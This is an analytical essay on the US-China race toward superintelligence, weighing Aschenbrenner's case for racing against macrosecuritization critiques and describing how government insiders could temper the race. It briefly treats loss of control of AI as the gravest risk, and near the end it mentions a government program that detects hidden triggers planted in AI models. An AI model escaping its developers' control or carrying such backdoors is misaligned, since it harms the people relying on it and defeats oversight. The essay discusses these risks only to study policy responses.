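In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner starts his argument about China from military power. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, to compress a century of military research into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. By his count, the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a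 nuclear power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones might find and disable its missiles and submarines. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is not evidence that such a lead would be decisive against a country that does.

In 2024 he thought China would start racing once its leaders understood what AGI could do, and that it could then catch up by building faster and by stealing. In the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought security at American AI companies was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model.

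The argument about safety depends on the size of the lead. Suppose AI systems have begun doing AI research, so that each generation quickly builds a smarter one, and the developers see signs that they can't trust the newest model. If China is two years behind, the United States can pause for six months and put its computing power into alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. It will still be a year and a half ahead. If China is two months behind, the same pause would give up the lead, and Aschenbrenner expects that nobody would risk it. Elsewhere in the essay he compares a lead of one to two years with a lead of one to two months.

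Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s the superpowers could cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would gain much by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in superintelligence is decisive, a small violation could win the contest, and each side would expect the other to cheat. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would get a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and on the spread of weapons.

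The plan looks most dangerous at the moment the offer is supposed to be made. A government about to lose permanently has strong reasons to attack first, and Aschenbrenner concedes in the same chapter that the incentives for first strikes will initially be "tremendous". He argues that the deal would make an attack unnecessary. But the country promising noninterference could soon break its promise without consequence, and it is not obvious why Beijing would believe it.

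Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its advantage in AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that sided with it. He hoped that even the adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing. The plan involves more persuasion than Aschenbrenner's, but it also needs the democracies to get ahead first. In January 2025 Amodei added that a temporary lead might become lasting, since AI can help build better AI.

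By 2026 he was saying more about how to use a lead. In a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer of a few years, some of which they could use to build AI more carefully. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Aschenbrenner had hoped a lead would allow this kind of pause, but this one was much smaller in scale and taken by one company alone.

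Military writers have also combined the two aims. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, calls for a war philosophy that would let the "Free World" both win the race to AGI and avert the existential risks the winner would still face.

### Making humanity the thing to protect

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed the idea of macrosecuritization in a 2009 article. They had noticed that some security claims are about protecting something larger than a state, such as the West, socialism, Islam or all of humanity. When such a claim succeeds, it organizes smaller conflicts beneath it. During the Cold War, for example, many regional rivals had to fit their own quarrels into the contest between the superpowers.

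Aschenbrenner's "free world" is also bigger than a state, so strictly speaking he is attempting a macrosecuritization. But he places China outside it, as the main threat. He asks for secrecy, a military advantage, and companies that work closely with the intelligence agencies, much as someone who cared only about the United States would. If AI itself is the threat to humanity, China is a potential victim and might be a partner.

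Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, studied how often the wider kind of claim succeeds. His 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto is about why the great powers have agreed on some threats to humanity and not on others, a puzzle that a colleague praised in the tribute *Nathan Sears*. The day before he died, he presented a paper on why states fail to securitize threats to humanity, according to the memorial notice *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

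Sears looked at ten cases. Four concern nuclear weapons: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the spread of the bomb, the fear that smoke from a nuclear war would cause a global winter, and the movement to prohibit nuclear weapons. The others are biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, the more recent idea of a climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI.

A case counts as a macrosecuritization failure if someone with a reasonable claim to authority warned that humanity's survival was at stake and that extraordinary action could still save it, but states then did too little to remove the danger or reduce it to a tolerable level. Four of the ten cases were at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons.

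The coding requires a lot of judgment. The ozone hole is an easy case, because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible and then did so. Biological weapons are harder to code, because the superpowers signed a convention banning them in 1972 and the Soviet Union then ran an enormous secret program in violation of it. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) uses a stricter standard, by which every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far and two of Sears's four successes would count as failures.

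Sears attributes the failures to competition between two views of the same danger. In one, the technology threatens everybody, so states should restrain themselves together. In the other, the danger is that a rival will get ahead, so each state should protect itself with military strength. He finds that efforts to protect humanity fail when the great powers put national security first, because they then never agree that the common threat takes precedence.

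### The attempt to control the bomb

The attempt to control atomic energy shows how this happens. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for a UN commission to work out how to rid national arsenals of atomic weapons. The UN set it up in January 1946. In March, a committee reporting to Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. This body would have taken every technology involved in making a bomb out of national hands while leaving humanity the benefits of nuclear power, according to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025).

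Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the UN that June, made it tougher. Violators would face certain punishment, and no country could use its veto to escape it. The United States would keep its own bombs until the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss inspection.

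Each plan's order of steps left one side exposed. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own program while the United States still had the only bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would disarm with no way to check whether anyone else was building a bomb. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

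Sears's explanation fits these events fairly well, since both governments worried less about the bomb's danger to the world than about the other side gaining an advantage. But rhetoric in Washington may have mattered less than the explanation suggests. Matthew Rendall, who builds on Sears's work, writes in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* that Truman was only half persuaded by the case for international control, and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. If so, a fully committed Truman might still have failed, and Aschenbrenner could say the same of an American president who sought a deal with Beijing today.

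Rendall also draws a lesson about timing from the episode. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time most of them agreed that it did, governments had built their defenses around it, and it had become hard to get rid of. He thinks AI could go the same way, because the chance of disaster at each further step may look small enough to accept. If he is right, people who want to change how governments think about AI have more influence early on than later.

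Access to government did not help the atomic scientists much. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr, who was as well placed as any insider could be, argued for international control in person to both Churchill and Roosevelt and persuaded neither. Most of his colleagues began to campaign only after the war, when the government needed them less.

*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* offers a rival explanation, that these failures come from the division of the world into sovereign states. If that is right, governments will compete over dangerous technology regardless of how their officials describe it, and an insider who changes the official language will have little other effect.

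Making humanity the thing to protect also has dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a reply to an earlier article by Sears, ask who gets to speak for humanity. They worry that a dominant power would pursue its own interests in humanity's name, as states did when they used violence in the name of civilization. They also point out that Sears applied the standard language of security, with its emergencies and exceptional measures, to the whole planet. If an official persuaded her agency that AI threatens everyone, the agency might therefore cooperate with China, or it might plan to sabotage any data center in the world that it considers too large.

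Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, describes national and human survival as often intertwined, since a policy that ends in the collapse of civilization also fails to keep the nation alive. An insider can therefore tell a general that an AI nobody controls would be as bad for the United States as for anyone, without asking him to care about humanity more than about his country.

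### Sears against Aschenbrenner

In the summer of 2024 Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, used Sears's thesis to attack *Situational Awareness*. He counted 31 mentions of national security and six of humanity. Of its seven uses of "existential", he found that only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three refer to a race with China. These counts understate Aschenbrenner's concern about the common danger, since his chapter on China warns several times of self-destruction. Futerman makes a stronger point when he notes that the scenario that worries Aschenbrenner most is the theft of a model by China or another adversary.

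Futerman mainly accuses Aschenbrenner of passing off a choice as a forecast. Aschenbrenner writes as though anyone who understands AGI must conclude that the national security establishment will take charge of it. But securitization depends on persuading an audience, and Aschenbrenner helps persuade officials by telling them a race is inevitable. Once they believe national survival depends on AGI, they will race whether or not anyone is racing against them.

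Futerman also doubts that a government with a lead would use it to work on safety. It would have to stop treating AI as a struggle for survival after spending years and a great deal of money convincing itself that AI was one. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after the German bomb program had failed. He thinks national securitization would also crowd out existing safety work, such as testing, technical standards and legal duties for developers, all of which came about through ordinary politics.

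Aschenbrenner expected AGI to be enormously expensive. Futerman argued that if only a government crash program could pay for it, the world could delay AGI by not starting one. Private companies have since found far more money than this argument assumed they could, so delaying AGI now requires restraining them.

Commenters raised two objections to Futerman's use of Sears. Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure includes the failure to deal with a danger, and Futerman had written that national securitization was therefore dangerous "definitionally". One commenter replied that nobody can prove a fact about the world by definition. Futerman conceded that he had put it badly and that the definition was slippery. He restated his claim as a causal one, that states are less likely to deal with the danger when the national account wins.

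That version is not circular, but ten cases are a small test, and the causation could run the other way, because a government that already expects its rival to cheat has good reason to speak of national security. A better test would use cases where the official language changed while the rivalry stayed the same. The nonproliferation case is also open to interpretation. Sears counts it as a partial success for the protection of humanity, while Aschenbrenner cites the same regime as proof that his plan can work, because the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear power in exchange for restraint and backed the bargain with its military.

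The other objection was that Futerman had no feasible alternative. The commenter who made it thought sensible measures faced too much political opposition. Donald Trump was likely to be the Republican nominee, and his running mate, JD Vance, seemed to regard AI safety as a liberal cause. The commenter thought national security officials might have enough influence with Republicans to make a difference. He wanted outreach to those officials, not necessarily a Manhattan Project, but he expected the outreach to lead more or less inevitably to one. Safety-minded people who go into defense agencies often reason this way, but few would admit so plainly that they expect that result.

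Futerman replied that pessimism about one plan was no reason to support another with a poor record. He said that Republicans care about things other than national security, and that the ordinary kinds of governance his opponent was willing to give up on were still available. Another commenter agreed that Aschenbrenner was wrong to treat a race as the only conclusion open to informed people, since governments might treat AGI as a common threat. He still thought Aschenbrenner was more likely than not to be right about the best course, though he was very unsure.

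### Three ways to lose

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) makes a fuller case against racing. It argues that a country racing to superintelligence could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of what it builds.

The simplest of these dangers is that the United States could lose the race, since at most one side can win. In the paper's view, China is not yet set on racing to superintelligence, but American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

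In Rendall and colleagues' account, uncertainty on all sides could help turn a race into war. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two countries might each believe they were ahead and expect to win. They also share Katzke and Futerman's worry about a preventive attack. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, was already a possible cause of war between the United States and China. But Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Even so, leaders who fear a first strike may be just as quick to attack if their fear is mistaken.

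The paper describes loss of control as the worst danger. A race tempts developers to skimp on safety, leaves less time for alignment research, and encourages secrecy, which makes it hard for outsiders to notice a problem. Even if most developers are careful, the least careful one may decide the outcome for everyone.

They argue against Aschenbrenner that many things would have to go right. China would have to refrain from a preventive war. The United States would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. Washington would also have to want a safety regime, but the Trump administration has talked about dominance and shown little interest in alignment. They add, much as Katzke and Futerman did, that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator at home.

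They are less confident about what to do instead. A worldwide moratorium would need intrusive monitoring, and in the long run better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Their most practical suggestion is that countries share what they learn about alignment, since no government gains if its rival loses control of an AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing needs little trust and could start before any treaty. But it would not slow a race by itself, and some alignment research also makes AI more useful, so officials might be reluctant to hand it over.

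### The disagreement in numbers

A small calculation helps to show where the two camps part. Let *r* be the chance that people lose control of AI, *w* the chance that China wins if they do not, and *c* how bad a Chinese victory would be on a scale where loss of control counts as 1. Then:

Expected loss = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *w* × *c*

Suppose *r* is 0.20 and *w* is 0.10 if the United States races, and *r* is 0.10 and *w* is 0.40 if it goes slower. These values are only for illustration, since nobody knows the true ones. The expected loss is then 0.20 + 0.08*c* from racing and 0.10 + 0.36*c* from going slower. Racing is better only if *c* is above about 0.36, that is, if a Chinese victory would be more than about a third as bad as losing control.

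So two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about racing. Aschenbrenner would put *c* high because he argues that superintelligence would remove the usual ways dictatorships end: robot soldiers would not join coups, and lie detection could expose every dissenter. Someone who thinks life under a lasting Chinese hegemony would still be worth living for most people, and that losing control of AI means extinction, would put *c* much lower.

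The result also depends on how China reacts. If American racing makes China race too, the United States takes on the extra danger and gains little. The last row of the table covers this case, with *w* assumed to rise to 0.35.

| | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going slower | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Racing, China does not respond | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Racing, China races too | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

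In that case, going slower is better even for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be just as bad as losing control of AI. This is why it matters so much whether talk of a race can provoke one, and why even a very hawkish insider might have reason to temper the race.

Aschenbrenner would reject the assumption that racing raises *r*. He thinks a race that produces a two-year lead makes loss of control less likely, because the leader has time to stop. That is true only if the leader does stop. Suppose *r* is 0.08 when a government with a long lead uses it for safety and 0.25 when it presses on. Racing then brings *r* below 0.10, the figure for going slower, only if the chance that the government will stop is nearly nine in ten. Futerman doubts that a securitized project could stop, and Rendall and colleagues have doubts about this administration. On either view, the chance would be well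 below that.

The formula leaves out the danger of war and treats an American victory as costless, and both omissions favor racing.

In the forum debate over the commission's proposal, one participant wrote that pushing for an arms race would be bad even if there were only a 5 percent chance that alignment is hard. Another replied that this wouldn't convince people who think an AI loyal to Beijing would be about as bad as an uncontrolled one and who put the chance of a Chinese victory above 5 percent. The first thought it unreasonable to consider the two outcomes about equally bad, since China's values presumably include people existing and having mostly good lives.

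To test the claim, suppose that when alignment is hard, racing always ends in loss of control and going slower never does, so that *r* is 0.05 for racing and zero for going slower. With *w* at 0.10 and 0.40 as before, racing is better if *c* is above about 0.16. A 5 percent chance is therefore enough to rule out racing only for people who think a Chinese victory would be less than about a sixth as bad as losing control. If China responds by racing too, the threshold rises to about 0.74, and the same 5 percent rules out racing for everyone except people who think a Chinese victory would be at least about three-quarters as bad as losing control.

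## How insiders could temper the race

If talk of a race can help to start one, an insider can do some good just by keeping officials from exaggerating what China is doing. An insider might also steer fear of China toward precautions that protect the Chinese as well, write limits on military AI into official rules, or keep the two governments talking. People in and around the government have tried all four, but it is much harder to show that policy would have been worse without their efforts.

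### Correcting estimates of China

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, an Air Force general, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publish her method or say how much of the money would come from the government. Commentators nonetheless compared her $70 billion figure with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research, which made China appear to be outspending the American military by more than 17 to 1.

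In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, written at CSET during its first year, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated how much the Chinese government could plausibly have spent on AI research in 2018. They started from the finance ministry's totals for science and estimated what share went to AI. For basic research, they searched the grants of China's main science foundation for terms such as "machine learning". For applied research, they read the descriptions of 594 projects in government funding calls, first counting only those that clearly involved AI, then adding any that involved robots or "smart" systems. China publishes no budget for military research, so they treated the ministry's unexplained spending as possibly military and assumed that AI got a similar share of it.

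| | Total, 2018 | Share for AI | Spending on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion |
| Applied research and development | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Military research | up to $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| All | | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

Acharya and Arnold rated their certainty about the total as very low and asked readers to take only the order of magnitude from it. The order of magnitude seems safe. Their looser count of applied projects gave 13 percent of the funding, which they rounded down to 10, but using 13 would raise the top of the range only to about $10 billion. The American government planned to spend about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, so neither side was far ahead. Jamieson may have been counting private money and finished systems. If so, she and CSET could both be right, and the commentators were the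 ones mistaken.

At least one news article misreported the correction. In February 2020 Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the government, followed up on CSET's estimate. Conservative Daily News (2020) quoted their warning that the two programs CSET had sampled made up only about 10 percent of the $60 billion that China spent on civilian research of every kind. But the same article wrongly reported that China had spent the whole $60 billion on AI, more than ten times CSET's highest figure for civilian AI research. It also reported that President Trump's next budget would raise AI research funding by roughly 70 percent.

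Helen Toner, who helped found CSET after nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI, spoke to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in June 2019. In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), she said she wanted the commissioners to stop thinking of AI as something like a rocket, which a country can keep to itself. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in any sentence about policy to see whether it still made sense. Five months later, the commission warned that Chinese AI could undermine American economic leadership and bring "an asymmetrical advantage in warfare", according to TechNode (2019), which also listed China's weaknesses in chips and talent.

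By 2023, fear of China had become an argument against regulating AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned a Senate hearing that regulation could slow American companies enough for China to get ahead. Toner and two co-authors replied in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that Chinese researchers they had talked to thought China's language models were at least two or three years behind. They had found 17 Chinese models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three trained on Chinese chips. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had launched its answer to ChatGPT with prerecorded demonstrations. They argued that the United States could therefore regulate AI without letting China get ahead. Congress passed no general law on AI over the next two years.

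Estimates of the gap go out of date quickly. In September 2025 Toner told Wiblin that it was about nine months and might be longer. The most careful recent measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months before it. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that nobody outside could have trained for. V4 scored 97 percent on a well-known mathematics competition, where the best American model scored 100, but only 44 percent on a private software engineering test, where the American model scored 78. On CAISI's overall scale, the American model's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

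CAISI is not a security agency, but it began as the AI Safety Institute, whose first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, is well known for warning about AI takeover. Its report is probably the clearest case of a government office finding that a Chinese company had made less progress than it claimed. The effect did not last long. Less than three months later, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came first in six of seven categories on a public ranking, and the Washington Examiner's *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift — it's a Trojan horse* described new alarm that the American lead was vanishing.

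Even an accurate number is unlikely to calm officials who share Jacob Helberg's view that only a lasting lead is safe. It is also unlikely to calm Michael Kuiken, who still assumed in May 2025 that China's "best is behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025).

The gap between American and Chinese models also doesn't show what Beijing wants. Toner saw little sign that Chinese leaders expected AGI soon, and The Wire China found no signs of a large state investment in a project to build it. If officials accepted these findings, that would temper the race to AGI more than any benchmark result. But intentions are harder to measure than model performance and can change without warning.

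Some of CSET's findings have been worrying. After reviewing more than 18,300 public contracts, its researchers concluded that the Chinese military might be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more, the South China Morning Post reported. A later CSET study drew on 59 articles by Chinese officers, engineers and academics in Chinese journals. Many of the writers thought their military was behind the American one. They complained about its data, sensors and testing, and worried that unreliable AI might start or widen a war. These worries are evidence against the common American fear that China's generals will field anything that works. But experts in both countries who want bigger budgets have a reason to say their side is behind.

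Some of this work was apparently meant to lower the risk of an arms race. In the forum argument over the Manhattan Project proposal, one participant recalled that CSET had been known as "very anti-escalatory" when Jason Matheny ran it. The participant said effective altruists helped debunk hawkish claims about Chinese AI because they thought the claims were false and made a race more likely. Another participant objected that export controls on chips, which CSET's research had encouraged, were a central example of hawkishness. The first replied that some supporters liked the controls because they held China back without speeding up the United States. These hedged recollections from one person are decent evidence of what people at CSET intended, but little evidence of what they achieved.

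The record on the second point is discouraging. Axios reported in January 2025 that President Biden's top officials brought every conversation about AI back to China. By then such research had gone on for five years, and CSET alumni held senior White House posts. Every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch," according to the report, as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. CSET's best-documented effect on policy, as Toner acknowledged to 80,000 Hours, is that its analysis helped the government restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. Officials might have been more alarmed without the corrections, but nobody has shown this.

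### Turning fear of a rival into shared protection

Correcting an estimate only works when the fear is exaggerated. When the fear is justified, or when officials won't give it up, an insider can still influence how they respond. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells borrow the term "positive linkage" from Buzan and Wæver for cases in which a state makes others safer by protecting itself against a danger they share. For example, the United States might require safeguards against AI-aided biological weapons, such as stricter screening of DNA orders, purely to protect Americans, but preventing an epidemic would also protect people in China.

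When states see each other as the danger, one state's efforts to protect itself make the other less secure, as in the security dilemma. But a measure aimed at a rival can still have a useful side effect. For example, guarding AI models against Chinese theft also keeps them from terrorists.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think national measures may lead to international ones, because a government can act at home sooner than it can reach an agreement with its rivals. They cite biological weapons as a precedent, saying that states gave them up for reasons of national security before negotiating a treaty. The American case fits this account well, since President Nixon renounced the weapons in November 1969, more than two years before countries began to sign the treaty.

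Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was one of the people who argued for Nixon's decision. He had advised the government's arms control agency and knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. When Meselson visited the army's biological weapons laboratory in 1963, his hosts told him that germs were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. He saw this as a reason for the United States to avoid biological weapons entirely, because a country that already had nuclear weapons would only lose if poorer countries learned to kill on the same scale for less money. He could make this case to Kissinger without asking him to put humanity ahead of the United States.

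Britain had already proposed a treaty when Nixon made his announcement, so diplomacy and national decisions overlapped. Ken Alibek, who helped run the secret Soviet program before he moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the American work had continued in secret. A measure that protects both sides may still fail to reassure a rival, particularly if inspectors cannot confirm it.

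Biological weapons were also an easy case, because the United States gave up something it hardly needed. AI is useful for nearly everything an army does, so few generals would consider it as dispensable as Meselson considered biological weapons. Positive linkage is more promising for particular dangers, such as engineered pathogens or AI that escapes its developers' control, than for military AI as a whole.

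An insider who uses fear of China to win support for a safeguard risks strengthening that fear. One participant in a forum discussion acknowledged this risk but thought insiders could reduce it by choosing measures carefully. His example was a device that reports where an exported chip is, which officials could defend simply as a way to enforce existing law. A useful test is whether a measure would still be worth having if China turned out to be harmless, as DNA screening would be but a crash program in military AI would not.

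A government body's mandate influences which arguments it considers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells sorted passages in 25 texts by theme. In Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for 20 percent of the coded passages and militarization for under 2 percent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, regulation accounted for 3 percent and militarization for nearly 11, and the report mentioned China 696 times. An insider will probably find it easier to raise precautions in a civilian office than on a defense commission.

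In 2026 even an administration hostile to AI regulation accepted some precautions in the name of security. On June 2 President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary assessments of the most advanced models' cyberattack capabilities (Fudan University, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration*, 2026). Three days later he signed a memorandum for the military and intelligence agencies. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two documents as a turn toward caution after a period in which companies faced relatively few restrictions. But according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memorandum directs agencies both to adopt AI faster and to guard the best models from foreign adversaries.

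The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that AI systems in use must be "robust, steerable, controllable". Nine months earlier, Toner had told Wiblin that "steerability" was a better word than "alignment" for the problem of making AI do what people intend. The shared wording doesn't show that she or people like her influenced the White House, because the word was already common among AI developers and there is no public evidence of how it got into the text.

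### Writing limits into official rules

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, which told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI more quickly and to help keep the United States in the lead. A companion framework barred them from removing people from the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also barred them from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to estimate the civilian deaths from a strike without rigorous testing and trained supervision. Many other risky uses required testing and human oversight, although senior officials could waive some of those requirements.

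Biden's 2023 executive order had put Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and a deputy chief of staff in charge of preparing the memorandum. Two of the senior White House officials working on AI and technology at the time, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, had come from CSET, so people from a think tank with roots in AI safety were close to the drafting. But the government has not said who wrote which passage, and Chhabra was better known for his work on China than for worrying about an AI catastrophe. Safety-minded insiders are plausibly responsible for some of the prohibitions, but this is not documented.

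The memorandum bound only federal agencies, and any later president could cancel it. Trump did so on June 5, 2026, about 19 months after it was issued. Its replacement, known as NSPM-11, forbids the use of AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies now get little guidance on how to protect people's rights. The new memorandum also removes limits that AI companies had written themselves. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI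 and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, which Paul Scharre's team drafted, has lasted much longer. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain weapons before anyone builds them. After three changes of president and a revision in 2023, it was still in force when Trump signed his memorandum. This is probably partly because it bans very little. A Pentagon directive also attracts less attention than a document with a president's name on it. However, Crowell & Moring expected an update soon that could radically change the American approach.

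The other limit from late 2024 involved China directly. When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that November, they affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own account of the meeting. The statement has no legal force and no means of verification. It also covers only the decision itself, so an AI system could still analyze the satellite images that convince a president that missiles are on their way.

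The United States gave up nothing in Lima because it had already adopted the same policy in its 2022 nuclear review. American officials had been asking China and Russia to match that policy, and China now agreed to it for the first time. Congress put a similar principle into a defense law the following month, so the American commitment does not depend on Biden's memorandum. Neither government is known to have withdrawn the statement, and human control of AI came up again in their 2026 talks.

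Sixteen months before the Lima meeting, the Center for a New American Security, the think tank where Scharre worked, urged the government to make military AI a central part of its nuclear diplomacy with China (CNAS 2023). The overlap makes influence plausible, but officials already had a policy to offer and their own reasons for offering it, so they may not have needed the advice.

### Keeping channels to the rival open

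Negotiating even one sentence takes contact between the two governments. Sullivan defended that contact as part of "managed competition", by which he meant competing hard without letting the rivalry become a war. In the interview that 80,000 Hours republished, he compared the rivalry to a chronic condition that no grand bargain will cure. In office, he met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, for long private talks in Vienna, Malta, Bangkok and Beijing, while the administration kept tightening its chip controls. In Bangkok, they agreed to hold government talks about AI that spring.

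Managed competition reduces the danger of war more than it slows the race. Sullivan also worried that Pentagon bureaucracy was slowing AI adoption and that China's military might be better placed to use the technology. If a grand bargain is impossible, an agreement to stop short of superintelligence presumably is too.

Chhabra helped lead the American delegation to the AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Toner told Wiblin that the United States sent some of its best-informed AI policy people, while China sent diplomats who specialized in America and knew almost nothing about AI. She thought the meeting went neither terribly nor especially well. The mismatch suggested to her that AI was not a priority for the Chinese government.

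One participant in a forum discussion argued that people who worry about AI need the national security establishment because its officials know most about making treaties between rivals. He argued this even though, in the same exchange, he listed massacres that American agencies had abetted during the Cold War. Arms control supports his argument, since only people with clearances and technical knowledge of weapons can say what a country could safely give up and how to detect cheating by a rival.

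But experience has also taught many of these officials to distrust agreements with China. Toner's main example is from 2015, when Xi promised President Obama that China would stop stealing trade secrets from American companies. She says the general view in Washington is that the spying resumed within months. Many of the people who now work on AI policy worked on cybersecurity then and remember the episode. Insiders' expertise may therefore make them better at writing a verifiable deal but less inclined to propose one.

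Channels to China also close easily. Beijing suspended most talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Toner says China knows the Americans usually want talks more than it does, and that it asks for something in return for resuming them. More basically, the two governments do not agree on what AGI is, whether anyone will build it soon or whether it would be dangerous. An American official who wanted to negotiate about AGI would first have to convince Chinese officials that it matters, and in doing so might convince them to build it.

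Toner's example of how an insider could help in a crisis, which she called "grandiose," is Robert Kennedy in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. She had read in a biography of Lyndon Johnson that Kennedy influenced the decisions because he thought more about civilians than the other people in the room did. Kennedy also carried the secret offer that helped end the crisis to the Soviet ambassador, so it mattered both that a channel existed and that someone was willing to use it. But insiders' reputations for restraint sometimes rest on what they and their friends wrote afterward, and White House tapes released later show Kennedy arguing for harsher action early in the crisis.

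### What each job allows

Someone choosing a government job would want to know which of these things it would let her do.

| Job | Best chance to temper the race | Documented so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Correcting estimates of China | Official reports cite the corrections | Others decide what follows from them |
| Evaluator | Correcting estimates, testing for shared dangers | Published measurements of Chinese models | Results go out of date in months |
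| Program manager | Putting safety requirements into research and contracts | Open research on flaws in AI systems | No say over strategy toward China |
| Appointee | Writing rules, negotiating with China | The 2024 memorandum and the Lima statement | A successor can undo the work |

Analysts need the least permission because they can publish an estimate, or send it to their superiors, without anyone agreeing to change a policy. But this also means their superiors can accept the estimate and change nothing. Evaluators have more leverage if the government makes a test a condition of using a model, but the assessments in the June 2026 order are voluntary.

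Program managers, who run research programs or purchases, get little attention in this debate, but they decide what contractors must build and how the government will test it. In 2019 the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, began a program to detect hidden triggers planted in AI models. The government's standards institute has published test data from the program that anyone can use, including Chinese researchers, which is a small example of positive linkage. Contracts may matter more as the government buys more AI. One contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* expects government and corporate purchases over the next three years to decide which AI firms operate at scale for a generation.

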